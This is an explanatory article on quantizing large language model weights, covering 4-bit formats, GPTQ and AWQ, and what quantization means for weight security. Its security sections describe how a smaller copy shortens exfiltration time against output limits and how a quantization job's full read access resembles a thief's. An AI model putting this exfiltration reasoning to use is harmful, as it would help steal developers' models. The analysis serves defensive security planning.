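# Quantized copies of frontier AI models and the security of model weights

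## Weights, number formats and the size of a copy

Quantization is a way of storing a trained AI model in less space. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The largest models have trillions of weights, and developers have usually stored each one in 16 bits. Quantization maps every weight to one of a small set of values, so 8 or even 4 bits are enough. The quantized model is still complete, but it takes up less memory and costs less to run, so developers quantize models routinely.

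Quantization also makes a model easier to steal, because a thief has less data to carry away. How much easier depends on how small a copy can get before its abilities suffer, and on who can make such a copy.

### What a thief gets with the weights

Running a language model means turning text into numbers and multiplying them by the weights, layer after layer, to get a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The calculation gives the same result on anyone's machines. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, lists only two other things that someone with the weights would need. One is computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, the plan of layers into which the weights fit. An engineer can memorize that plan, and a thief might be able to infer it from the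 structure of the weights.

Training a model costs far more than running it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $490 million at rental prices of around two dollars an hour. That figure leaves out the many experiments a developer runs before the final training run, which account for most of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for roughly $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Compute bills have grown since. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

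The weights are the result of the research and contain only part of the know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, but much of the rest is in code, documents and people's heads. Someone with a stolen copy could use the model at once but would still be poorly placed to build its successor. Weights are also easier to guard than know-how, because they form a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few secured servers. Jason Clinton, who was Anthropic's chief information security officer when VentureBeat interviewed him, said he spent almost half his working hours thinking about protecting "that one file".

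### Rounding a weight to four bits

A format with *b* bits has 2^*b* codes, which gives 65,536 at 16 bits, 256 at 8 and 16 at 4. The common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, are floating-point, so some bits set a number's size and others its digits. Eight-bit and 4-bit formats come in floating-point and integer versions. The usual 4-bit floating-point format can express only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Four-bit integers are evenly spaced, and a symmetric scheme uses those from -7 to 7.

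Real weights are mostly small fractions, so the stored codes need a second number, the scale, to restore their size. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) gives the standard recipe. Divide the weight by the scale, round to the nearest integer, and clamp anything outside the permitted range to the end of that range. To read the weight back, multiply the integer by the scale. In symbols, for a weight *w* and a scale *s*:

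*q* = clamp(round(*w* / *s*), -7, 7), and the restored weight is *s* × *q*.

(The recipe also allows for a zero-point, an offset that shifts the whole grid when the weights do not center on zero. The symmetric version does without it.)

Take four weights: 0.9, -0.35, 0.12 and -0.7. The largest has to land on 7, so the scale is 0.9/7, or about 0.1286.

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
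|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.900 | 0 |
| -0.35 | -2.72 | -3 | -0.386 | -0.036 |
| 0.12 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.129 | +0.009 |
| -0.7 | -5.44 | -5 | -0.643 | +0.057 |

Each error here is at most half a step, about 0.064. But the step depends on the largest weight in the group, so one outlier can make the others much less accurate. If the first weight were 9.0 instead of 0.9, the scale would grow tenfold, the second and third weights would both round to zero, and the last would come back as -1.29, nearly double its true value. A smaller scale would reduce the rounding error in the ordinary weights but clip the outlier, so any choice of scale has to balance rounding error against clipping error.

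The usual remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier harms only its neighbors. As *TTQ* (2026), a paper on quantizing models while they run, sums up the trade, larger groups save memory and smaller groups reduce the error. The cost is easy to work out:

bits per weight = bits in each code + (bits in the scale ÷ weights in the group).

Four-bit weights with a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights take up 4 + 16/128 = 4.125 bits each. With a scale for every 32 weights, they take up 4.5 bits each. MXFP4, an industry-standard 4-bit floating-point format, also uses groups of 32, but its scale is only 8 bits, so each weight takes up 4.25 bits. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) lists the same figure for MXFP4.

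Round-to-nearest is weak because it treats each weight alone. A model's outputs are sums over many weights, so rounding one weight to the farther value can offset the error in another. *Up or Down?* (2020) showed, on image-recognition networks, that rounding every weight to its nearest value is not the best choice for the network as a whole. GPTQ also relies on this offsetting, correcting rounding errors as it goes.

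A 4-bit copy matters much for security only if it still performs well. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) provides some evidence that it can. In the paper's tests, a version of the open model Qwen3.5-397B in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, averaged 79.0 on six benchmarks, against 80.3 for the reference model. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 85.1 to 78.9. That version also rounded the activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, which may account for some of the loss. A thief who only wanted a smaller file could leave the activations unrounded.

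### After training or during it

Everything so far describes post-training quantization, which rounds the weights of a finished model. It needs the weights, some computing power and, for the better methods, calibration data (sample text that shows which rounding errors matter most), but not the developer's training data or help. The software company Red Hat, for example, made a 4-bit version of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the page for Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), this reduced the model's disk size by about 75%. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which used this copy in its experiments, reports that the experts (blocks that hold most of the model's weights) are stored as symmetric 4-bit integers in groups of 128, while the attention layers and a few other parts remain at 16 bits.

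Quantization-aware training rounds the weights while the model is still learning, so the model can settle on weights that work well after rounding. Training relies on slopes, which measure how the error would change if a weight moved slightly. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so it provides no useful slope. *SiLQ* (2025) uses the common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which rounds the weights when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the slopes. SiLQ also trains the step sizes used for rounding along with the weights.

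*Up or Down?* reports that quantization-aware training gives excellent results but takes time, both to retrain the model and to tune the settings. That may be a modest addition for a developer with a training pipeline already running. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI, lists MXFP4 weights produced this way. NVIDIA states on its page for the model that the low-precision training ran from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, when a model with general knowledge of text starts learning from examples of good answers. A thief would need a large cluster and suitable data to retrain a frontier model, and would give up part of the saving that made the theft attractive. Post-training quantization is the more plausible route for anyone who wants to shrink a model before moving it.

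### The arithmetic for a trillion weights

A thief would have to take all of a model's weights, even if the model uses only a fraction of them for each token. Most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain a pool of blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion for any one token, choosing 16 experts out of 896. Stealing just 104 billion weights would not work, because the router chooses again for every token and different text uses different experts. As Lee and colleagues point out, whoever serves such a model has to store the full pool.

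A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per weight. At 8 bits it takes up 1 TB, ignoring the scales. At 4.125 bits it takes up about 516 gigabytes (GB), including about 16 GB for the scales. The 16-bit file is about 3.9 times as large as the 4.125-bit file.

The time to move a file is its size in bits divided by the bandwidth of the connection. The figures below assume the connection runs at full speed without interruption.

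| Bits per weight | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | A device that would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 4 TB portable solid-state drive |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 2 TB portable solid-state drive |
| 4.125 | 516 GB | 1.15 hours | 4.8 days | 1 TB memory card |

A drive sold as 2 TB holds almost exactly 2 TB, so in practice the 16-bit file needs the next size up. The 4-bit file is slightly too large for a 512 GB card, but it would leave nearly half the space free on a 1 TB microSD card, which is about the size of a fingernail. Quantization makes little difference to someone who can carry a storage device out of a building, since a 4 TB drive also fits in a pocket. It saves that person some copying time and perhaps some anxiety.

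The smaller file size matters more when the weights are stolen over a network, and how much more depends on how quickly the owner would notice. Cutting the transfer from four and a half hours to one may not change the outcome if nobody checks the traffic until morning. Cutting it from eighteen days to five could easily matter if the security team reviews its logs once a week. Transfer time is the file's size divided by the bandwidth. Quantization reduces the size, while output limits, the caps on outgoing data that RAND has proposed and Anthropic uses, reduce the bandwidth. An owner who set a limit for the 16-bit file would have to make it 3.9 times stricter for the 4-bit copy to take as many days to steal.

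Real files are somewhat larger than the simple arithmetic suggests. Lee and colleagues put the released 4-bit files of Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, at roughly 595 GB, or 4.76 bits per weight rather than 4.125. According to AMD's *Hands-on Quantizing and Serving of Large Models*, the next version, K2.6, stores its experts as 4-bit integers in groups of 32, and its attention layers and several other parts in 16 bits. If K2.5 has the same layout, the smaller groups alone raise the average to about 4.5 bits, assuming 16-bit scales, and the unquantized parts raise it further.

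Models are also growing, which can offset the space saved by quantization. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per weight, and about 1.5 TB if every weight took 4.25 bits. A 4-bit copy of K3 is therefore three-quarters the size of an uncompressed trillion-weight model.

A smaller copy is quicker to move and also cheaper to run, because it needs fewer chips. With 80 GB of memory per chip, 2 TB of weights need 25 chips and 516 GB need 7, not counting the working memory the model uses for the text it is processing. A buyer of stolen weights who could never assemble the larger machine might well be able to assemble the smaller one.

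### The access that quantization seems to need

RAND based its 2024 analysis partly on the assumption that frontier models are large, which makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. It also observed that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights. A server that answers customers' questions must use the weights but needs to send out only text, so an owner can place the weights behind an interface that accepts prompts, returns answers and has no command for copying the file.

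Quantization does not fit this arrangement, because the job reads every weight in the model and writes out a complete working copy at a quarter of the size. The procedure is ordinary. In AMD's guide, a single script runs it, spreading a large model across several chips, and MXFP4 needs no calibration data. To a monitoring system, an engineer preparing a cheaper version for customers and an intruder preparing a smaller file to steal would look much the same until the file leaves. A company that wants the savings therefore seems to have to give some person or program the very access that a guarded system is meant to refuse.

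## GPTQ, a method that corrects rounding errors as it goes

The access a quantization job needs depends on the method. GPTQ is a useful example because it is still popular and its steps are public. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues introduced it in *GPTQ* (2022) as a way to quantize models with hundreds of billions of weights in a few hours, without retraining them. The conference version came out in 2023 as *OPTQ*, so the literature uses both names. GPTQ rounds the weights in a fixed order, and after each rounding it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error.

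### The objective for one layer

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers, its inputs, and multiplies them by a table of weights *W* to produce another list, its outputs. Each row of *W* produces one output, and each column holds the weights that multiply one input. GPTQ runs calibration data through the model and collects the inputs that reach the layer, one list for every token. Together these lists form a table *X*, and the layer's outputs are *WX*. GPTQ then looks for quantized weights *Ŵ* that keep the outputs close to the originals:

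minimize ‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

The expression is the sum of the squared differences between the original outputs and the quantized ones. A rounding error therefore matters only as far as it changes the outputs on the calibration text. A large error in a weight has almost no effect if that weight's input is nearly always zero.

The sum splits by rows, so each row of *W* is a separate problem. A row of 4,096 weights, each rounded to 4 bits, has 16^4096 possible roundings. Birnick (2025) notes in *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* that finding the best one is in general NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for every case. GPTQ quickly finds a good rounding, which may not be the best one.

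The objective also counts a squared error the same in every layer, although some layers may matter more to the model's answers. But this lets GPTQ finish one layer without using the later ones, which is why it needs so little hardware.

### Rounding one column at a time

The corrections depend on a matrix, *H* = 2*XXᵀ*, which summarizes the calibration inputs. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is twice the sum, over all calibration tokens, of input *i* times input *j*. The entries on the diagonal measure how large each input tends to be, and the others measure how far the products of two inputs add up instead of canceling out. (Mathematicians call *H* the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error.)

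GPTQ goes through the columns of *W* in order. At each column it rounds the weight in every row and then changes the weights to the right. If *w_q* is the weight it has just rounded, every remaining weight *w_j* in the same row changes by

Δ*w_j* = −(*w_q* − round(*w_q*)) × [*H*⁻¹]_*jq* / [*H*⁻¹]_*qq*

Here *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of the part of *H* that corresponds to *w_q* and the weights after it. The formula gives the best adjustment if those later weights stay unrounded. But GPTQ must round them too, so it rounds each in turn and adjusts the weights after it to compensate for the error. The error from rounding the last column can't be corrected this way because no weights remain to adjust.

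For example, suppose a row has two weights, 1.4 and 2.3, and the scale is 1, so that only whole numbers are available. The calibration data consists of two tokens with inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then *H* has 10 in both diagonal entries and 8, or 2 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 2), in the other two. Its inverse has 10/36 on the diagonal and −8/36 elsewhere.

GPTQ rounds the first weight from 1.4 down to 1, an error of 0.4. It then changes the second weight by −0.4 × (−8/36) / (10/36) = +0.32, from 2.3 to 2.62. The second weight therefore rounds to 3, whereas round-to-nearest would have made it 2.

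| Method | Weights | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (1, 2) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 and 2.3 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Round-to-nearest | 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.21 |
| GPTQ, first weight first | 1 and 3 | 5 | 7 | 1.01 |
| GPTQ, second weight first | 2 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.81 |

Round-to-nearest lowers both weights, so both outputs are too low. GPTQ moves the second weight farther from its original value but still more than halves the output error. If the products of the two inputs had summed to zero over the tokens, the off-diagonal entries would have been zero, and GPTQ would have made no adjustment and given the same result as round-to-nearest.

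The last row of the table shows that the order can matter. Starting with the second weight leads to 2 and 2, the best answer here, but starting with the first does not.

### Fixed order, blocks and the Cholesky step

*Optimal Brain Compression* (2022) used the same update rule before GPTQ, in a method called the Optimal Brain Quantizer (OBQ). At each step, OBQ rounds the weight that would currently add the least error. The order differs from row to row, so every row needs its own sequence of inverse matrices, and the work for a layer with *r* rows and *c* columns grows as *r* × *c*³. OBQ took about an hour on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 25 million weights, and would have been far too slow for a model thousands of times larger.

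Frantar and colleagues found that choosing the order carefully gains little on large layers. They suggest this is because OBQ leaves its worst roundings until the end, when few weights remain to compensate for them. GPTQ therefore uses the same fixed order in every row. Since *H* depends only on the inputs, all rows can share the same inverse matrices. This reduces the work to the larger of *r* × *c*² and *c*³, a 4,096-fold reduction for a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

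A direct version of this would still run slowly on a graphics processor (GPU). Each update touches a huge table of numbers but does very little arithmetic on each, so most of the time goes to moving data to and from memory. Because the rounding of a column depends only on the changes made to that column, GPTQ works on blocks of 128 columns and updates the columns outside a block only after finishing it. This makes the method about ten times faster on very large models.

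The remaining difficulty is that small calculation errors build up when an inverse matrix is updated thousands of times. These errors can eventually push the weights in the wrong direction and ruin the layer. Frantar and colleagues report that this almost certainly happens in at least a few layers of models with more than a few billion weights. GPTQ needs only one row of each successive inverse, so they compute all of those rows at the start with a Cholesky decomposition, a standard and stable way to factor a matrix into triangular parts. They also add 1 percent of the average diagonal entry of *H* to each entry on its diagonal, a step called damping that keeps the matrix invertible.

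### Results in 2022 and since

Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on the OPT and BLOOM families, whose largest members, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, were then the biggest openly available models that use all their weights for every token. For calibration, they used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens (262,144 in total) from C4, a collection of text from randomly crawled websites. On a single Nvidia A100 chip with 80 GB of memory, quantizing OPT-175B took 4.2 hours and quantizing BLOOM-176B took 3.8.

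The main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. These are the scores on WikiText2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles:

| Weights | OPT-175B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, original | 8.34 | 8.11 |
| 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 10.54 | 8.37 |
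| 4 bits, GPTQ | 8.37 | 8.21 |
| 3 bits, round-to-nearest | about 7,300 | 571 |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 8.68 | 8.64 |
| 3 bits, GPTQ, groups of 128 | 8.45 | 8.26 |

Round-to-nearest at 4 bits left OPT-175B with a worse score than the original OPT-13B, which is less than a tenth of its size and scored 10.13. At 3 bits, it made both models unusable. GPTQ lost almost no quality at 4 bits and fairly little at 3. The 3-bit OPT-175B took up about 63 GB and ran on one A100, while the 16-bit original needed five.

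Quantization generally degraded larger models less. At 4 bits, GPTQ raised the perplexity of OPT-125M, the smallest model in the family, from 27.65 to 31.12, a far larger increase than for OPT-175B. OPT-66B was an exception to the trend. Its perplexity rose from 9.34 to 14.16 at 3 bits, perhaps because many units in its early layers were inactive. The trend is bad for the security of frontier models because the models most worth stealing are also the largest.

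The 2022 comparison somewhat overstates GPTQ's advantage, because its main tests gave each row of weights a single scale, and round-to-nearest does much better with small groups. In *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on Qwen3-8B, a newer and much smaller model, with groups of 128 weights. At 4.125 bits per weight, round-to-nearest reached a perplexity of 10.30 and GPTQ 10.10, against 9.73 for the original. On the knowledge test MMLU, the original scored 73.0 percent, GPTQ 71.8 and round-to-nearest 69.7. The gap widened at 3.125 bits, where GPTQ scored 65.8 and round-to-nearest 47.9. Error correction therefore improves a 4-bit copy a little, but it can determine whether a 3-bit copy is worth having.

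### The link to Babai's algorithm

For almost three years GPTQ worked well in practice, but there was little theory to explain why such a short-sighted procedure succeeded. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, and independently Birnick, proved that it is the same as an algorithm the mathematician László Babai published in 1986 for a lattice problem.

A lattice is a regular arrangement of points, like the crossings on a sheet of slanted graph paper. In the two-weight example, every pair of whole-number weights gives a pair of outputs, and plotting these pairs as points forms a lattice. Weights of 1 and 2 give the point (4, 5), and weights of 1 and 3 give (5, 7). The original weights give (5.1, 6.0), which falls between the lattice points. Quantizing the row well means finding the lattice point closest to (5.1, 6.0), which is called the closest vector problem.

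Babai's algorithm sorts the points into parallel lines, one for each value of the first weight. It picks the line nearest to the target and then the nearest point on that line. In the example it picks the line for a first weight of 1 and then the point (5, 7), exactly as GPTQ did. The nearest point overall, (6, 6), lies on the next line over, so the algorithm misses it. With more weights the lines become planes and higher-dimensional spaces, but the procedure is the same. (Babai's algorithm usually starts from the last dimension, so Chen and colleagues state the result for GPTQ running from the last column to the first. They also leave out the preparatory step in which lattice algorithms look for a more convenient set of directions.)

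The equivalence gives GPTQ an error guarantee. Each choice misses by at most half the spacing between neighboring lines or points, and because the misses are at right angles to each other, their squares add up:

total squared error ≤ ¼ × (sum of the squared spacings)

In the example, the squared spacing is 1.8 between lines and 5 between points on a line, so the error for any pair of weights is at most ¼ × 6.8 = 1.7. With round-to-nearest, the error on the same inputs can reach 4.5. Chen and colleagues also show that if the weights fall evenly between the lattice points, the average error is a third of the bound, or about 0.57 here, compared with 0.83 for round-to-nearest.

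The guarantee covers one layer's outputs on the calibration inputs, and a small error there does not ensure good answers from the whole model. It also assumes that GPTQ never clips a weight to fit the permitted range, but ordinary 4-bit GPTQ does, and its adjustments can push a weight out of range.

The order of the columns also affects the bound. Finding the best order is another NP-hard problem, but GPTQ users have long had a quick rule for starting with the columns whose inputs are largest. In one block of Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues found that this rule cut the sum in the bound by about 35 to 50 percent for some layers. Their own, more careful rule lowered the sum slightly further, with modest gains in accuracy.

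Chen and colleagues also designed HPTQ, a version that never clips. It uses a single scale for a whole table of weights, allows integers of any size, and stores them in a Huffman code, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. At an average of 3.125 bits per weight, Qwen3-8B quantized with HPTQ scored 71.0 percent on MMLU and had a perplexity of 10.34, compared with 12.77 for ordinary GPTQ. Most of that gain came from the storage scheme, since round-to-nearest with the same kind of code reached 10.75.

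Variable-length codes make it harder for a chip to read weights quickly, but that matters less in a file used only for transport. A trillion weights would take up about 391 GB at 3.125 bits each, down from 516 GB at 4.125. Whether a trillion-weight model would tolerate 3.125 bits as well as Qwen3-8B is uncertain, though Chen and colleagues found that in the Qwen3 family, too, larger models generally lost less.

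### Four-bit floating-point formats

The original GPTQ tests used evenly spaced values. Newer chips also support MXFP4 and NVFP4, formats with unevenly spaced values and small groups of weights. NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, so it uses 4.5 bits per weight, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. MXFP4 restricts each scale to a power of two, so a group whose ideal scale is 1.4 must use 1 or 2, which makes its weights less accurate.

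Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, adapted GPTQ to both formats. Their version, MR-GPTQ, first multiplies each small block of weights by a Hadamard matrix, a table of plus and minus ones multiplied by a constant. This spreads an outlier over the whole block instead of letting it dominate the scale. When the model runs, the inputs go through a matching rotation, and the two cancel out. MR-GPTQ also searches for scales that reduce the squared error, and it fixes them before it reorders the columns. This avoids a reshuffling step that would slow the finished model by 10 to 20 percent.

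The 16-bit original of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 78.9 on four tests. In MXFP4, round-to-nearest scored 69.3, ordinary GPTQ 70.6 and MR-GPTQ 73.7. In NVFP4, the scores were 74.7, 75.7 and 75.8, so MR-GPTQ barely improved on ordinary GPTQ in that format. The quantized versions also used activations rounded to 4 bits, and Egiazarian and colleagues attribute about half the loss to this. They report that large models can keep 98 to 99 percent of their original accuracy in either format.

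The rotation does not always help. Combined with round-to-nearest, it lowered the NVFP4 score from 74.7 to 74.1, because NVFP4's groups of 16 values already confine most of the damage from an outlier. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) similarly found, across six models, that rotation and error correction helped MXFP4 considerably, while the same rotation was often redundant or harmful for NVFP4. An engineer or an intruder would therefore have to choose the format and the method together.

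Chen and colleagues point out that MXFP4 and NVFP4 hardly clip at all, since the largest weight in each small group sets the scale. But the error bound still does not apply to them directly, because it relies on the even spacing of a lattice and their values are unevenly spaced.

### Experts that receive few calibration tokens

In mixture-of-experts models, some experts may get little calibration data, because each expert's inputs *X* come only from the tokens that the router sends to it. With the 262,144 tokens of the original experiment, a model that picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, as Kimi K3 does, would send an average of about 4,700 tokens to each expert. Many experts would receive far fewer because the distribution is very uneven.

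That matters because *H* needs at least as many tokens as the layer has inputs, often several thousand in a large model. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that with fewer tokens, *H* has no inverse and GPTQ can run only because of the damping. Birnick shows that as the damping outweighs the data, GPTQ turns into round-to-nearest. *EAQuant* (2025) describes a further risk for an expert with only a handful of tokens, which is that the quantization settings may fit outliers or noise in the small sample.

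*Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) suggests that experts specializing in less common tokens are more sensitive to quantization than the others, so its method stores them with more bits. The method identifies these experts by how little the router's weights for them changed during fine-tuning. A thief who had only the finished model could not calculate that change, though the developer easily could.

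Better calibration data is easier to get. *EAQuant* balances the data so that rarely used experts get enough of it. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, describes calibration data made up of prompts from many fields and answers generated by the original 16-bit model. This text activated nearly all the experts and resembled what the model would produce in use. (The Baichuan team used another rounding method, AutoRound, but saved the result in GPTQ's file format.) Someone preparing to quantize a stolen model might be able to collect such text in advance as a paying customer.

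Standard software now deals with part of the problem. For methods such as GPTQ, a quantization tool called LLM Compressor replaces the usual expert blocks with a version that includes every expert in calibration, according to the documentation of vLLM, an open-source project for running language models.

### What a GPTQ job reads, holds and writes

GPTQ needs the original weights, the code that describes how the layers fit together, the tokenizer that turns text into tokens, and some calibration text. It works through the model one transformer block at a time. Each block is a group of layers that the model repeats many times, and in OPT it contains six linear layers.

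| Step | Reads | Holds in memory | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a block | The block's 16-bit weights | The block, on the GPU | Nothing |
| Run the calibration text through the block | The block's inputs for every token | One matrix *H* for each layer | Nothing |
| Round the columns | *H* and the 16-bit weights | The adjusted weights and the errors of up to 128 columns | Low-bit codes and scales |
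| Run the text through the quantized block | The same inputs | The quantized block | Inputs for the next block |
| Save the model | All codes and scales, and any parts left at 16 bits | Very little at once | A complete quantized copy |

The fourth step means each block is calibrated on the slightly distorted inputs it will receive in the finished copy. Frantar and colleagues found that this brought noticeable improvements with negligible extra computation. Birnick describes a refinement that also keeps the inputs from the original model, so that later layers can correct some of the error from earlier ones. It needs this second set of inputs but no further access to the weights.

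A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB at 16 bits, but if it is divided into 60 equal blocks, each block takes up only about 33 GB. According to the vLLM documentation, the *H* matrices have to be almost as large as the weights they represent, which adds up to another 33 GB. If each token's input to a block has 7,000 numbers at 16 bits, the inputs for all 262,144 tokens take up 3.7 GB. The total is around 70 GB, a tight fit for a single 80 GB chip. If it does not fit, the tool can load single linear layers instead of whole blocks, as vLLM's *Sequential Onloading* explains, and it can also move the *H* matrices off the GPU. Both options save memory but take longer.

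The rest of the model can stay in ordinary memory or on a disk. Running the 16-bit model at a useful speed would take 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, but quantizing it can take just one. An owner therefore could not rely on the number of chips in use to detect quantization.

Red Hat (2026) reports that GPTQ took 3.9 hours on one GPU, or one hour on four, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would take about 130 GPU-hours. At the 2022 rate for OPT-175B, it would take only 24. These are rough guesses because the chips and models differ. Even the higher one would cost less than $300 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Epoch AI used to estimate the cost of training Grok 4.

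An outsider can easily obtain everything GPTQ requires except access to the original weights. The calibration text can come from public websites, and the software is free. GPTQ also needs far less memory than it would if it calculated gradients, as training does.

A program could quantize the model one block at a time, saving the quantized version of each block and deleting the 16-bit original from memory before loading the next. The work could be spread over days. Nobody has to look at the weights, and the algorithm needs no outside connection. The only lasting output is the quantized copy, which can stay on the machines that made it, so an owner could in principle confine the entire job to those machines.

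## AWQ and methods that need little or no calibration data

GPTQ runs calibration text through a model to measure how each input to a layer varies with every other input. Another widely used method, activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ), needs only the typical size of each input. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, developed it for running language models on small machines such as laptops. Several other methods use no text at all. These text-free methods matter for security because an owner who withheld calibration data would hinder a thief only if copies made without it were much worse.

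### A few channels cause most of the damage

A channel here is one column of a layer's weight table, so all its weights multiply the same input. Some inputs are usually much larger than others, and a large input magnifies any rounding error in its channel.

Lin and colleagues tested how much this matters by rounding OPT models to 3 bits, in groups of 128, while leaving a small share of the channels at 16 bits. They chose those channels by the size of their inputs, by the size of their weights, or at random. These are the perplexities on WikiText:

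| Channels left at 16 bits | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| All (the original) | 10.86 | 10.13 |
| None | 23.54 | 46.04 |
| 0.1%, with the largest inputs | 11.58 | 10.51 |
| 1%, with the largest inputs | 11.39 | 10.43 |
| 1%, with the largest weights | 22.37 | 48.96 |
| 1%, at random | 24.23 | 42.00 |

Leaving 1% of the channels unquantized prevented nearly all the damage from quantization, but only when the researchers chose the channels based on their inputs. Choosing the channels with the largest weights was hardly better than choosing at random.

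AWQ does not store the important channels at 16 bits, because chips handle a table of mixed formats poorly. But keeping 1 percent of the weights at 16 bits instead of 3 would add just 0.13 bits per weight on average, which a thief who cared only about file size could accept.

### Scaling a channel before rounding it

AWQ multiplies the weights in an important channel by a factor *s* before rounding them, and divides the channel's input by *s* when the model runs. Without rounding, the two changes would cancel out:

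(*w* × *s*) × (*x* / *s*) = *w* × *x*

With rounding, the division also shrinks the error. Rounding to the nearest integer misses by about a quarter of a step on average, whatever the number. If Δ is the group's scale before the multiplication and Δ′ is its scale afterward, then on average

new error ÷ old error ≈ (Δ′ / Δ) × (1 / *s*)

The largest weight in a group sets the scale, so multiplying another weight usually leaves the scale unchanged. Doubling that weight then halves its error. But if the multiplied weight becomes the largest, the scale grows from Δ to Δ′, and the errors of all the other weights in the group grow by a factor of Δ′/Δ.

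Suppose a group has the weights 0.7, 0.26, -0.34 and 0.12, with inputs of 1, 10, 1 and 1. The exact output is 3.08. Quantizing the weights to integers from -7 to 7 gives a scale of 0.1.

| Factor for the second weight | Scale | Stored integers | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (round-to-nearest) | 0.1 | 7, 3, -3, 1 | 3.50 | +0.42 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 7, 5, -3, 1 | 3.00 | -0.08 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 5, 7, -2, 1 | 3.19 | +0.11 |

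Round-to-nearest turns the second weight from 0.26 into 0.3, and its input of 10 magnifies this error of 0.04 to 0.4. With a factor of 2, the weight becomes 0.52 and rounds to 0.5, while its input falls to 5. It therefore contributes 2.5 to the output instead of the exact 2.6. The other weights round as before because 0.7 is still the largest weight. With a factor of 4, the second weight becomes 1.04 and sets the scale. Its own error disappears, but the other three weights round more coarsely and the total error rises again.

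The same thing happened when Lin and colleagues scaled 1 percent of the channels in OPT-6.7B at 3 bits. A factor of 2 lowered the perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, but a factor of 4 lowered it only to 12.36. The factor of 4 changed the quantization scale in 21 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for the factor of 2.

AWQ has to choose a factor for every channel, and a layer can have thousands. It reduces the problem to one number per layer, the exponent α:

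*s* = (average size of the channel's input)^α

An α of 0 means no scaling, and an α of 1 scales each channel in full proportion to its input. In the example, the second channel's factor is about 2 at an α of 0.3 and about 4 at an α of 0.6. AWQ tries 20 values between 0 and 1, rounds the layer with each, and keeps the value that brings the layer's outputs on the calibration text closest to the originals. It also clips some of the largest weights where this reduces the squared error.

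### How AWQ compares with GPTQ

In the original tests, AWQ was slightly better than GPTQ. Meta's Llama-2-70B had a perplexity of 3.32 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, its perplexity was 3.46 with round-to-nearest, 3.42 with GPTQ and 3.41 with AWQ. At 3 bits, it was 3.98, 3.88 and 3.74, respectively.

AWQ also needed less calibration text than GPTQ. At 3 bits on OPT-6.7B, it did better with 16 sequences than GPTQ did with 192. Lin and colleagues also calibrated the model on medical abstracts and tested it on company emails, and vice versa. Compared with calibrating and testing on the same kind of text, this raised AWQ's perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 and GPTQ's by 2.3 to 4.9. AWQ takes only average input sizes and one exponent per layer from the text, which limits how much it can overfit the sample.

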